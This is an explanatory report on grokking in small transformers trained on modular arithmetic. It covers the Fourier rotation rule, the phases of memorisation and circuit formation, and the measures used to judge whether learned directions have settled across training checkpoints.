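# Grokking and the stability of learned representations across training checkpoints in small transformers

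## What are grokking, learned directions and checkpoint ladders?

Grokking is a delay in how some neural networks learn. They fit their training examples, but begin to get unseen examples right only after many times more training. Researchers study grokking mostly in small transformers, scaled-down versions of the networks behind chatbots, because small models train quickly and researchers can save their internal states as often as they like. They use the saved states to track the model's internal directions, which are patterns of activity that each represent a property of the input. Some directions stop changing long before training ends, which raises the question of what a measurement made at the end of training shows about them.

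A single checkpoint from the end of training describes the finished model, but it does not show when a direction settled. Researchers need to know this to explain how training changed the direction. For example, a researcher who compares a direction at steps 30,000 and 40,000 may attribute the change to the objective, the quantity that training minimises, when the direction was in place by step 15,000 and the later change came from small random movements.

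### A small transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The input is a sequence of three tokens, the units a transformer reads: the two numbers and an equals sign. Each number is an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 100 is close to 101.

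An embedding table turns each token into a vector, here a list of 128 numbers. Attention then moves information between positions, including from the two input numbers to the equals sign. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer of 512 simple units called neurons, then processes the vector at each position separately. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector they received. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The unembedding matrix turns the final vector at the equals sign into 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and the model's answer is the one with the highest score.

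The model's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations at that layer. The unembedding is the readout, the part that turns a representation into outputs. A language model has more of the same parts. Its tokens are words or pieces of words, it has dozens of layers, and its scores rank the candidates for the next token.

Elhage and colleagues also note that the residual stream has no built-in axes. Rotating every vector in it the same way, and rotating the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Two models can therefore behave identically even if every direction in their residual streams differs.

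### Training and the delay

At each training step, the model answers a batch of training examples, a formula called the loss scores the answers, and an optimiser slightly adjusts every weight to lower the loss. For tasks like this one, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. It is about 4.7 if the model gives all 113 answers equal probability, and 0 if it gives the right answer a probability of 1. Accuracy measures only how often the top-scoring answer is right, so the loss can keep falling, and the weights can keep changing, long after training accuracy has reached 100%. Held-out accuracy is accuracy on examples that the optimiser never uses. A model with high training accuracy and low held-out accuracy has memorised the training examples.

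Weight decay shrinks every weight at each training step, in addition to the update from the loss gradient. With the settings used by Nanda and colleagues, it removes 0.1% of each weight per step. A weight that received no gradient from the loss would shrink to about 37% of its original size in 1,000 steps.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer of about 400,000 parameters on tables of arithmetic and other operations, holding out part of each table. In their best-known run, which used half the table for division modulo 97 as training data, training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level.

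The length of the delay depends on the settings. On a table of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near the smallest workable training sets, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves tended to rise together. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) place grokking in a band of settings between those that lead to prompt generalisation and those that lead to permanent memorisation. They were able to shorten the delay by tuning the settings.

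Weight decay is a common cause of grokking, but it should not be part of the definition, because the well-known division run used none. In experiments by Power and colleagues, weight decay more than halved the data needed for the permutation task compared with most of the other techniques they tried. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their own set-up without weight decay or similar regularisation.

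Google PAIR calls modular addition the fruit fly of grokking, and two complete training runs on it are public. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* contains one-layer transformers of the size described above, with states saved throughout training. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and because these runs use all the training pairs at every step, each epoch is a single step.

| | Addition mod 53 | Addition mod 113 |
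|---|---|---|
| Pairs used for training | 1,404 of 2,809 | 3,830 of 12,769 |
| Length of run | 20,000 epochs | 40,000 epochs |
| Training accuracy passes 99% | epoch 93 | epoch 136 |
| Held-out accuracy passes 90% | epoch 1,637 | epoch 10,017 |
| Final accuracy, training and held-out | 100% | 100% |

The larger model took about 74 times as long to generalise as to memorise, the smaller one between 17 and 18 times.

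Grokking onset is the first step at which held-out accuracy passes a stated threshold. 575-lab uses 90%, but 95% is also common, so onsets from different studies are not exactly comparable. Later drops below the threshold do not change the onset. In the runs behind *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), accuracy fell back below 95% long after grokking, and classifying measurements by current accuracy alone would have mislabeled 47 late ones as pre-grokking.

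In the mod 113 run, 575-lab tracked how strongly and how cleanly the number embeddings follow a few wave patterns, which the model uses to add. Both quantities varied only by noise from epoch 15,000 onwards, the last 62% of the run. Measuring them at epoch 40,000 therefore gives the same result as at 15,000, apart from noise, but confirming this requires earlier checkpoints.

The measurements cover only the embeddings in one run, so they don't support conclusions about the rest of the network or about all grokking runs. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, trained other small networks on modular arithmetic and found that their embeddings kept compressing into fewer dimensions for at least 10,000 steps after the networks generalised.

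### Three ways to find a direction

A direction is a vector of length one in activation space that represents a concept or feature. Its dot product with an activation vector measures how far the activation lies along that direction. Researchers usually find a direction using one of three methods, which do not always give the same result.

The differences are easy to see in a model with only two activations, because each input can be plotted as a point. Suppose that inputs with some property cluster around (2, 0) and inputs without it cluster around (0, 0). Both clusters have a variance of 1 in every direction, plus an extra variance of 8 along the diagonal (1, 1) from an unrelated feature.

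The difference of class means subtracts the average activation of the inputs without the property from the average of those with it:

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (2, 0) − (0, 0) = (2, 0).

Scaled to length one, that is (1, 0), the horizontal axis, which is exactly how the property shifts the activations.

A linear probe is a classifier that tests whether a property can be read from activations. It computes σ(w·x + b), where x is the activation vector, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into a probability, and training chooses the weights w that sort the inputs best. The direction is w, the arrow perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. In the example the best weights are not horizontal. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give the correction that turns a difference of means into a good classifier for data of this kind: multiply it by the inverse of the covariance matrix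 Σ, which records how the points spread around their class means. Here Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and

w = Σ⁻¹d = (10/9, −8/9),

an arrow about 39 degrees below the horizontal. The tilt pays because it makes the diagonal smear nearly cancel out.

A probe is trained to tell the classes apart as well as possible, which is different from finding a concept's true direction. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested this in a toy experiment and then in image classifiers with concepts they had inserted themselves. Classifier weights separated the classes better, but the difference between the class means was closer to the true direction. In language models, Marks and Tegmark found that the two kinds of probe classified true and false statements about equally well, but the difference-of-means directions had more influence on the model's output.

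The gap between the probe and the difference of means matters more when there are several checkpoints to compare. If further training in the example reduces the extra variance along the diagonal from 8 to 2 without moving the cluster centres, the difference of means stays the same, but the probe rotates from 39 to 27 degrees below the horizontal. The property still shifts activations as it did before, so someone who tracked only the probe would wrongly report that the concept's direction had changed.

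Researchers usually discard the length of a probe's weight vector and keep only its direction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) explains that the length is meaningless when a probe separates its training examples perfectly, because the weights then grow without limit unless something restrains them. Its probes had far more activations than examples to learn from, so they could separate all 148 of the concepts tested without training errors.

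The remaining method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), needs no labels at the start. An SAE is a second network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where most of the strengths f are zero. Each feature's direction d is a column of the SAE's decoder matrix. If an SAE for the toy model had learned one column along (1, 0) and another along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), it would rewrite the activation (3, 1) as 2 times the first column plus 1.41 times the second. Someone still has to work out what each column represents. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) do this by checking which features switch on when a concept is present.

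A single direction is not always enough to represent a concept. Appapogu and colleagues compared ten methods on concepts with many members, such as animals and countries, and found that representations with several dimensions and a well-placed starting point steered language models more reliably than single directions did. Similarly, a model that arranges the numbers in modular addition in a circle needs at least two dimensions to represent them.

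### Checkpoint ladders

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training. In this report, a "checkpoint ladder" is a series of checkpoints from one run, all measured with the same inputs, at the same layer, and using the same method to find the direction. The term is not standard, and most papers write "intermediate checkpoints" instead.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits what a ladder can show. 575-lab saved its models every 100 epochs, starting at epoch 100. The mod 53 model had memorised its training pairs by epoch 93, so its ladder has no checkpoints from before memorisation, and only the accuracy curve covers that period. The plots used to examine checkpoints can also miss structure. When 575-lab plotted the embeddings along their two directions of greatest variance, they looked alike at the start of training, in the memorising stage and in the finished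 model, because the circles were in planes that this plot did not show.

Retraining cannot always recover checkpoints that were not saved. An earlier mod 113 run with the same configuration, seed and data split ended with five wave patterns instead of four, and 575-lab attributes the difference to tiny rounding variations on the graphics processor, amplified over 40,000 steps. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* describes a procedure that guards against this problem. It scans each run without saving anything, picks the steps of interest by a rule fixed beforehand, and retrains from the same seed to save the model at those steps. It stops if a digital fingerprint of the retrained weights does not match the scan.

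Few people can afford to train their own ladder of language model checkpoints, so most work relies on Pythia. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia as 16 models at eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One set of eight was trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the other on a version with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, every model was trained on the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. The closely spaced early checkpoints make it easy to tell when early changes happen, but later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart.

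With a single run per size, researchers cannot tell which changes are due to chance in that run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs, using nine new random seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters.

### What can settle separately

A measured quantity has settled once it changes by no more than the measurement noise from then until training ends. Any claim of settling should name the quantity, because a model's behaviour, the information that one can read out of its activations, and the direction or neurons that carry this information need not settle together. In the extreme case, a rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe, behaviour stays fixed and a newly fitted probe reads the property as well as before, but the direction has turned. A common rotation turns every direction together and keeps the angles between them.

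Real training runs show milder forms of drift, which is change inside a model that continues while its behaviour stays the same. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports the average similarity between attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, in small transformers. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking, then fell to 0.88 while accuracy held.

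van der Wal and colleagues measured behaviour, readable information and direction on the same language-model checkpoints. For behaviour they used accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and also how far a checkpoint's individual answers agreed with those of the final model. That agreement kept rising until the end of training. For readable information they trained probes for seven properties of text, such as parts of speech and sentiment, and the scores climbed steeply until about step 10,000 and then stayed level on most tasks, except in the smallest models. For direction they took the angle between the subspaces that the probes used at neighbouring checkpoints. It shrank after step 10,000 but was still around 20 degrees at the end. Part of those 20 degrees may come from fitting a new probe each time and not from the model, which is a question about the instrument that the probe scores alone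 cannot answer.

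## How does a small transformer move from memorising to a general rule?

Modular addition is the best task for studying how a transformer moves from memorising to a general rule, because researchers know what the trained network computes. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered their one-layer transformer and found that it adds numbers by combining rotations around a circle. The network learns this rule gradually, over thousands of training steps in which held-out accuracy hardly changes.

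### Addition by rotation

The embedding table places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, a whole number from 1 to 56, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. At frequency 1, the numbers go around the circle in order, 3.2 degrees apart. At frequency 14, each number is 14 of those steps beyond the one before it. The embedding contains the cosine and sine of the angle, which are the point's coordinates.

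Attention and the MLP multiply the coordinates of the two inputs and combine the products into the position of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

These are the addition formulas from trigonometry. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because adding 113 to a number moves it a whole number of turns, back to the same point. Attention can compute products because it multiplies the information from each number by a weight that depends on the numbers. In the main model, two of the four attention heads did this, each for a single frequency, while the other two mainly made the embeddings larger.

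The readout then gives every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = Σ Aₖ·cos(wₖ(a + b − c)),

where the sum runs over the frequencies that the model uses and Aₖ is the amplitude of each. A cosine is never larger than 1, and for the right answer all of them equal 1. Fixed weights are enough for this step, because cos(w(a + b − c)) equals cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc), and the factors that involve c are constants.

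At frequency 14, the number 100 sits at 140.2 degrees and 50 sits at 70.1 degrees. These angles add up to 210.3 degrees, the position of 37, which is the right answer to 100 + 50. In coordinates, the cosine of 210.3 degrees is (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864.

In principle, one frequency would be enough, but the margin would be tiny. At frequency 1, the wrong answer 38 is 3.2 degrees from the right answer, 37, and scores 0.9985 against 1, a margin of only about 0.0015 per unit of amplitude. A higher frequency doesn't improve the worst case, because 113 is prime and so every frequency places the numbers on the same 113 evenly spaced points, just in a different order. At frequency 14, 38 is about 45 degrees from 37, but the wrong answer 45 is only 3.2 degrees away.

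Several frequencies together widen the gap because each has different close rivals. The main model used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At equal amplitudes of 1, they would score the candidates for 100 + 50 as follows (the totals use unrounded values):

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 (neighbour) | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
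| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 (best wrong answer) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The right answer now scores 2.41 higher than the next-best answer. To be ten times as probable, it needs a gap of 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Five frequencies of equal amplitude reach that gap with an amplitude just under 1 each, whereas frequency 1 alone would need about 1,500. The trained model's amplitudes are not equal, so its actual gaps differ somewhat.

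Nanda and colleagues tested the rule by ablation, removing parts of the network and measuring how performance changes. The readout relies on ten directions in the space of MLP activations, a cosine and a sine direction for each of five frequencies. When they kept only these directions, the loss halved. When they removed only these, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 of a uniform guess. This is unusually strong evidence that a behaviour depends on specific directions. Four other models, trained from different random seeds, used the same rule with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies were mostly different.

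### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues knew the rule that the finished model had learned, so they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They used two measures, restricted loss and excluded loss. Both start by using a Fourier transform to write the model's scores for all possible pairs of inputs as a sum of waves.

- Restricted loss is the loss that remains after deleting all the waves except a constant and those of the final model's key frequencies.
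- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what restricted and excluded loss measure. Suppose that partway through training, the general rule adds 6 points to the right answer for every pair. Memorisation adds 10 points to the right answer for training pairs, but to a wrong answer for held-out pairs. The model therefore gets every held-out pair wrong, by 10 points to 6. Restricted loss is calculated after removing most of the memorised points, which are spread over many frequencies, so the right answer now scores highest. This loss therefore falls when a working general rule is present, even if memorisation still hides it in the full model's answers. Excluded loss is calculated after removing the rule's 6 points and leaving the 10 from memorisation, so it rises as the model's training answers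 come to depend more on the rule and less on memorisation.

The example also shows why accuracy jumps. If the memorised points slowly fall from 10 to 5, held-out accuracy stays at zero until they drop below 6 and then goes straight to 100%.

In the main run, these measures divide training into three phases, followed by a stable period.

| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss | Sum of squared weights |
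|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | no clear fall yet |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | flat | falls smoothly |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly | falls sharply |

The circuit (the part of the network) that computes the general rule forms during the 8,000 steps when held-out loss is flat. Held-out performance jumps when the network loses the memorised solution. Memorisation ended at around step 1,400 in all five runs with this set-up, but the timing of the later phases varied between runs.

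A weakness of both measures is that they can be calculated only after training, because Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished model. They got similar curves when they instead calculated excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and took the largest value, which requires no knowledge of the final model. But neither version predicts when the jump will come.

Later studies also support the idea of hidden progress. For example, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, found that representations improve gradually before onset, contrary to an earlier account in which they barely change until then. The boundaries between the phases vary more between experiments. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained two-layer networks without attention on addition modulo 23 and split generalisation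 into two stages. In the first, the weights were still growing while weight decay pruned the weaker frequencies in each neuron. Weight decay dominated only from about step 10,000. So generalisation can begin before the weights as a whole start to shrink, unlike in the run by Nanda and colleagues.

### Why the general rule wins late

Liu and colleagues offered one of the earliest explanations. In their simplest model, the network adds the embeddings of the two inputs, and a decoder (the readout) turns the sum into an answer. Suppose the training data include 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9. If E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same vector for both pairs, so it gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram. The network can answer more held-out pairs when its embeddings form more of these parallelograms.

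Their effective theory, a term from physics for a simplified description that leaves out most of the details, ignores the decoder and assumes that training lowers

ℓ = average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² ÷ Σ|Eₖ|²,

where the average covers training pairs with the same sum, i + j = m + n. For ordinary addition, the loss is zero if the numbers lie evenly spaced along a line. Departures from this arrangement shrink exponentially, and the slowest one sets the time needed to generalise. Fewer training pairs mean fewer constraints and a slower approach. Below about 40% of all pairs, the constraints usually no longer force the numbers into a single line, and the theory predicts no full generalisation. With the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues found a threshold at about the same fraction in trained networks.

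They attributed the delay to the decoder learning too quickly relative to the embeddings, so that it fits the training data before the embeddings have any useful structure. The link between structured embeddings and generalisation has held up well, and the circles in modular addition are another example. But the effective theory doesn't include a memorising solution, so it can't explain how a network replaces one it has already learned.

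Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, addressed this gap. They treat the network as a mixture of a memorising circuit and a general one, and write the quantity that training minimises as

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2)·‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, and α sets the strength of weight decay. Even at 100% training accuracy, larger scores for the right answers still lower the prediction loss, but they require larger weights, which raise the second term. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller norm, and training gradually shifts weight to the more efficient circuit. A memorising circuit has to store every training pair, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. The cost of the general rule stays the same.

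For generalisation to be delayed, the general circuit must be slower to learn as well as more efficient. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two lookup tables, one general and one memorised, and let gradient descent adjust the strength of each. The simulation grokked when the general table was more efficient but slower to strengthen. When the general table was less efficient than the memorised one, held-out loss never fell, and when both tables were equally fast, there was no delay.

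They then tested the efficiency claim on real transformers. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger norms to reach the same scores, while networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric rule did not. The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, which led to two new predictions.

The first prediction was ungrokking, in which a network that has already generalised should lose the general rule if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size, because memorisation is then more efficient. Varma and colleagues trained on all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113 and then continued on small subsets of them. When the subset was below a fairly sharp threshold in size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero. As predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference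 to the final accuracy. This differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks train on new tasks, because the subsets contained no new examples.

The second was semi-grokking, a late rise to only partial accuracy, which the theory allows near the critical size but doesn't require. At least 6 of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs ended this way. These runs show that semi-grokking happens, but they support the theory less than ungrokking does. The experiments also showed that there is no single critical size. Networks starting from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach roughly 70% accuracy, while networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000.

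The role of weight decay has needed the most revision. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that grokking can occur without it and suggested that gradient descent itself might favour efficient circuits. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalised on modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norms kept growing, which is harder for Varma and colleagues' account to explain. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, the size of the updates relative to the weights, and describes networks that generalised quickly even though regular rescaling kept their norm constant. Truong, Doan and colleagues also found, in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), that holding the norm high delays grokking but doesn't prevent it.

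On the other side, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found a lower norm at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 of its runs with a delay. This is only a correlation, and finding the general rule might be what allows a network to shrink its weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) provides more specific evidence. Some of the weight-update methods it compared fitted the training data but never generalised. In those runs, a lot of weight remained in directions that didn't affect the training outputs, and weight decay would normally remove it. Grokking therefore doesn't require a falling norm, but efficiency is still a good explanation for networks trained with weight decay.

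### Multiplication on the same clock

The Fourier rule seems to apply to modular multiplication as well as addition. Earlier studies of multiplication had found that the embeddings used all the frequencies, with no small set standing out. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that this was a result of listing the numbers in the wrong order.

The powers of 3 modulo 113 run through every number from 1 to 112 before they repeat. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their logarithms are 2 and 3. Their product is 243, or 17 modulo 113, and its logarithm is 2 + 3 = 5. Multiplying numbers modulo 113 therefore means adding their logarithms modulo 112. A network can reuse the rotation rule for multiplication if it arranges the numbers around the circle by logarithm.

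Nguyen trained a transformer with the same architecture and settings as Nanda and colleagues. The model memorised the training pairs by about step 500 and generalised between steps 9,000 and 14,000. In the usual order, the strengths of the frequencies in its embeddings had a Gini coefficient of 0.07, where 0 means even and 1 means concentrated in a single frequency. In logarithmic order, the coefficient was 0.58 and four frequencies stood out. In that order, 496 of the 512 neurons responded mainly to one frequency, compared with none in the usual order.

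The same pattern appeared for ten primes between 59 and 113, and in about 80% of the random seeds for 113. Nguyen doesn't report removing the frequencies to see whether the model fails, so the evidence is weaker than for addition. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) provides some support, as it found a wave in logarithmic order in the weight changes during training on multiplication. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had already extended the approach of Nanda and colleagues to other kinds of operation that ordinary Fourier waves don't suit.

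The multiplication result also shows how work with checkpoint ladders can miss structure. Someone who tracked the embeddings in the usual order would have seen none at any checkpoint, even in the finished model.

### The final directions before the jump

Much of the final solution is present well before held-out accuracy rises. In one run that Varma and colleagues examined, the general rule contributed more than memorisation to the correct answers' scores by step 1,500, but held-out loss started to fall only at step 3,500. They warn that their method tends to overestimate the general rule's share, so the rule may have overtaken memorisation later than step 1,500.

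The choice of frequencies may depend on the random starting weights. Varma and colleagues note that the key frequencies are typically those that happened to be strongest at the start. He and colleagues worked out why for their two-layer networks. Every neuron begins with a little of each frequency. A frequency grows faster the stronger it already is and the better its waves in the neuron's input and output weights line up, so one with a small early lead comes to dominate. Their proof assumes small starting weights and a simplified neuron, and their main analysis covers training on all the pairs. When they held out some of the data, they found a noisier version of the same competition between frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to explain why training on these data selects waves at all, using the statistics of the training pairs.

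Even when a frequency appears early in training, the directions that represent it may change later. A frequency describes how activity varies from one input number to the next, and its directions describe where in activation space that variation lies. For example, a network could use frequency 14 throughout training while the cosine and sine directions for it rotated. Restricted loss would not detect the rotation, because it depends only on the output scores.

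Liu and colleagues compared directions by projecting the untrained embeddings onto the two directions along which the trained network's embeddings varied most. Much of the final arrangement was already visible. Some resemblance is expected, since training adds to the starting embeddings and doesn't replace them. In a more telling test, they reduced the embeddings at different points in training to a few directions. The network was more accurate with the directions from the end of training than with the directions along which its embeddings varied most at that point. The final directions were therefore useful before they became the most prominent.

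## How can one tell that a direction has settled?

It is hard to test whether a direction has settled, because some similarity measures cannot detect certain kinds of change, and others rise towards the end of training whether or not the direction has settled. Unevenly spaced checkpoints can also make a direction appear to settle at a particular point in training when it did not.

### One direction at two checkpoints

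The simplest measure is the cosine of the angle between the direction at one checkpoint and the direction at another. Both have length one, so the cosine equals their dot product:

cos θ = d(s) · d(t),

where s and t are the training steps of the two checkpoints. A cosine of 1 means that the directions are identical, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles.

Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random unit vectors has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n. The residual stream in the modular-addition models has 128 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.09, and only about one random pair in 20 has a cosine above 0.17 or below −0.17.

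The formula underestimates the chance level if activations vary mostly in a few dimensions. If they varied equally in ten of the 128 dimensions and not at all in the others, the standard deviation would be 1/√10, or 0.32. Truong found that embeddings kept compressing into fewer dimensions after the networks had generalised, so unrelated directions can look more alike by chance at late checkpoints. A safer baseline is to shuffle the labels, find a meaningless direction at each checkpoint, and measure how similar those directions are.

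Many plots show the cosine with the final checkpoint, d(t) · d(T), where T is the last step. The curve must reach 1 at T, where the direction is compared with itself, even if the direction was still turning quickly when training stopped. A plateau near 1 that starts well before the end is evidence of settling, but a steady climb to 1 is not.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) compares layers of Pythia models every 10,000 training steps with their final state, using dictionaries of features similar to those of an SAE. For the first two layers, the similarity reached 1 during the last third of training. The other layers had not converged by the next-to-last checkpoint, where deeper layers had lower similarity. Their similarity reached 1 only at the final checkpoint, where each layer was compared with itself.

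### Small turns that add up

Cosines between adjacent checkpoints have no guaranteed rise at the end, but they can hide a slow turn. Suppose a ladder has 21 evenly spaced checkpoints and every adjacent pair has a cosine of 0.997. That is an angle of only 4.4 degrees, and a plot of the 20 values would look like a flat line near 1. At least three different histories could produce it:

- The direction is fixed, and the 4.4 degrees are measurement noise. Checkpoints far apart then have the same cosine as neighbours.
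- The direction turns by 4.4 degrees each time, independently of the turns before. Each turn keeps 0.997 of the old direction and adds a random sideways part that averages out, so the expected cosine after 20 turns is 0.997²⁰, or about 0.94.
- The direction always turns the same way. The turns add up to about 89 degrees, and almost nothing of the original direction is left.

| Gap between checkpoints | Fixed, with noise | Independent turns (expected) | Same turn every time |
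|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.926 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.970 | 0.715 |
| 20 | 0.997 | 0.942 | 0.021 |

The first row is the same in all three cases, so only longer gaps can tell them apart. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, therefore compared every pair of checkpoints. They worked with image and recurrent networks and used whole activation vectors instead of fitted directions:

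M(i, j) = average over inputs x of cos(rᵢ(x), rⱼ(x)),

where rᵢ(x) is the activation vector for input x at checkpoint i. The cosines with the final checkpoint are the last column of this matrix, and the adjacent cosines lie next to its diagonal. Averaging all entries with the same gap gives a curve like the columns of the table. The average mixes early and late pairs, however, so a study of settling also has to keep track of when each pair starts.

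The direction in which a model's weights move can turn a long way over training even when local agreement is high. In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter transformer on short stories and a small retrieval task for 10,000 steps, saved it every 200 steps, and calculated the main direction in which the weights had moved. Over windows of 2,000 steps, Xu reports a local agreement of 0.997 to 0.998. But the main directions for the first 4,000 steps and the last 6,000 had a cosine of only 0.32, an angle of about 71 degrees. The result was the same for both random seeds. The early and late directions were still related, since the chance level with millions of weights is below 0.001.

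The contrast is probably less stark than it looks from these figures. Xu also compared consecutive windows with each other, after scaling the displacement at every checkpoint to the same length, and the average cosine was only about 0.80. The turn is also not pure drift, because Xu doubled the weight of the retrieval task in the loss at step 4,000, where the early period ends and the late one begins. Because different weights can produce the same activations, a turn in weight space does not show that any direction in activation space turned.

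### Planes and larger subspaces

In a modular-addition model, the cosine and sine directions for a frequency span a plane. If both rotate by 45 degrees within that plane, each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its old direction, even though the plane has not changed.

Principal angles compare the planes themselves. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the pair already used, and larger subspaces continue in the same way. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, then

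cos θ₁, cos θ₂, … = the singular values of UᵀV,

where the singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main axes. In the example both angles are zero, which is correct for the plane but misses the 45-degree turn inside it. Someone who needs to know whether the cosine direction itself has settled still has to compare it on its own.

The chance level also rises with the size of the subspaces. For random k-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space, the squared cosines average k/n. In 128 dimensions, this average is 0.016 for planes and 0.5 for 64-dimensional subspaces.

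Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) applies the same idea of successive smallest angles to patterns of activity across inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that CCA gives a perfect score whenever an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other. It therefore measures whether the same information is available but misses changes in where that information lies. CCA fails when there are more activations than inputs, because it then treats all full-rank representations as equivalent.

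### Whole spaces and common rotations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the inputs relate to one another at each checkpoint. Let X and Y be the activations at two checkpoints, with one row for each input and one column for each activation, after subtracting the mean of every column. The linear version, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) gives it, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

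where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the inputs have the same pattern of similarities at both checkpoints, up to a change of scale.

CKA does not detect a common rotation. *Geometric Stability* (2026) has a short proof. If Q is a rotation and Y = XQ, then

YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

CKA depends only on these matrices, which contain the dot products between all pairs of inputs. Rotation doesn't change the dot products, so CKA is exactly 1 after any rotation, even one that moves every direction by 90 degrees.

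CKA's insensitivity to rotation is useful when it is combined with a measure that responds to rotation. In networks that learned 20 image tasks in sequence, Si and Qin found that CKA was still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks in three of the four stages they measured, while correlations between the activation vectors for the same image had fallen much further. Much of the change in the activations had therefore roughly preserved the relations between images.

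CKA can also stay high when a low-variance direction is lost, because the squares in its formula give more weight to high-variance directions. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated directions with variances of 10 and 1, and the second disappears. CKA between the representations before and after the loss is 100 ÷ (√101 × 10), or 0.995, even if the concept of interest was in the second direction and is now gone.

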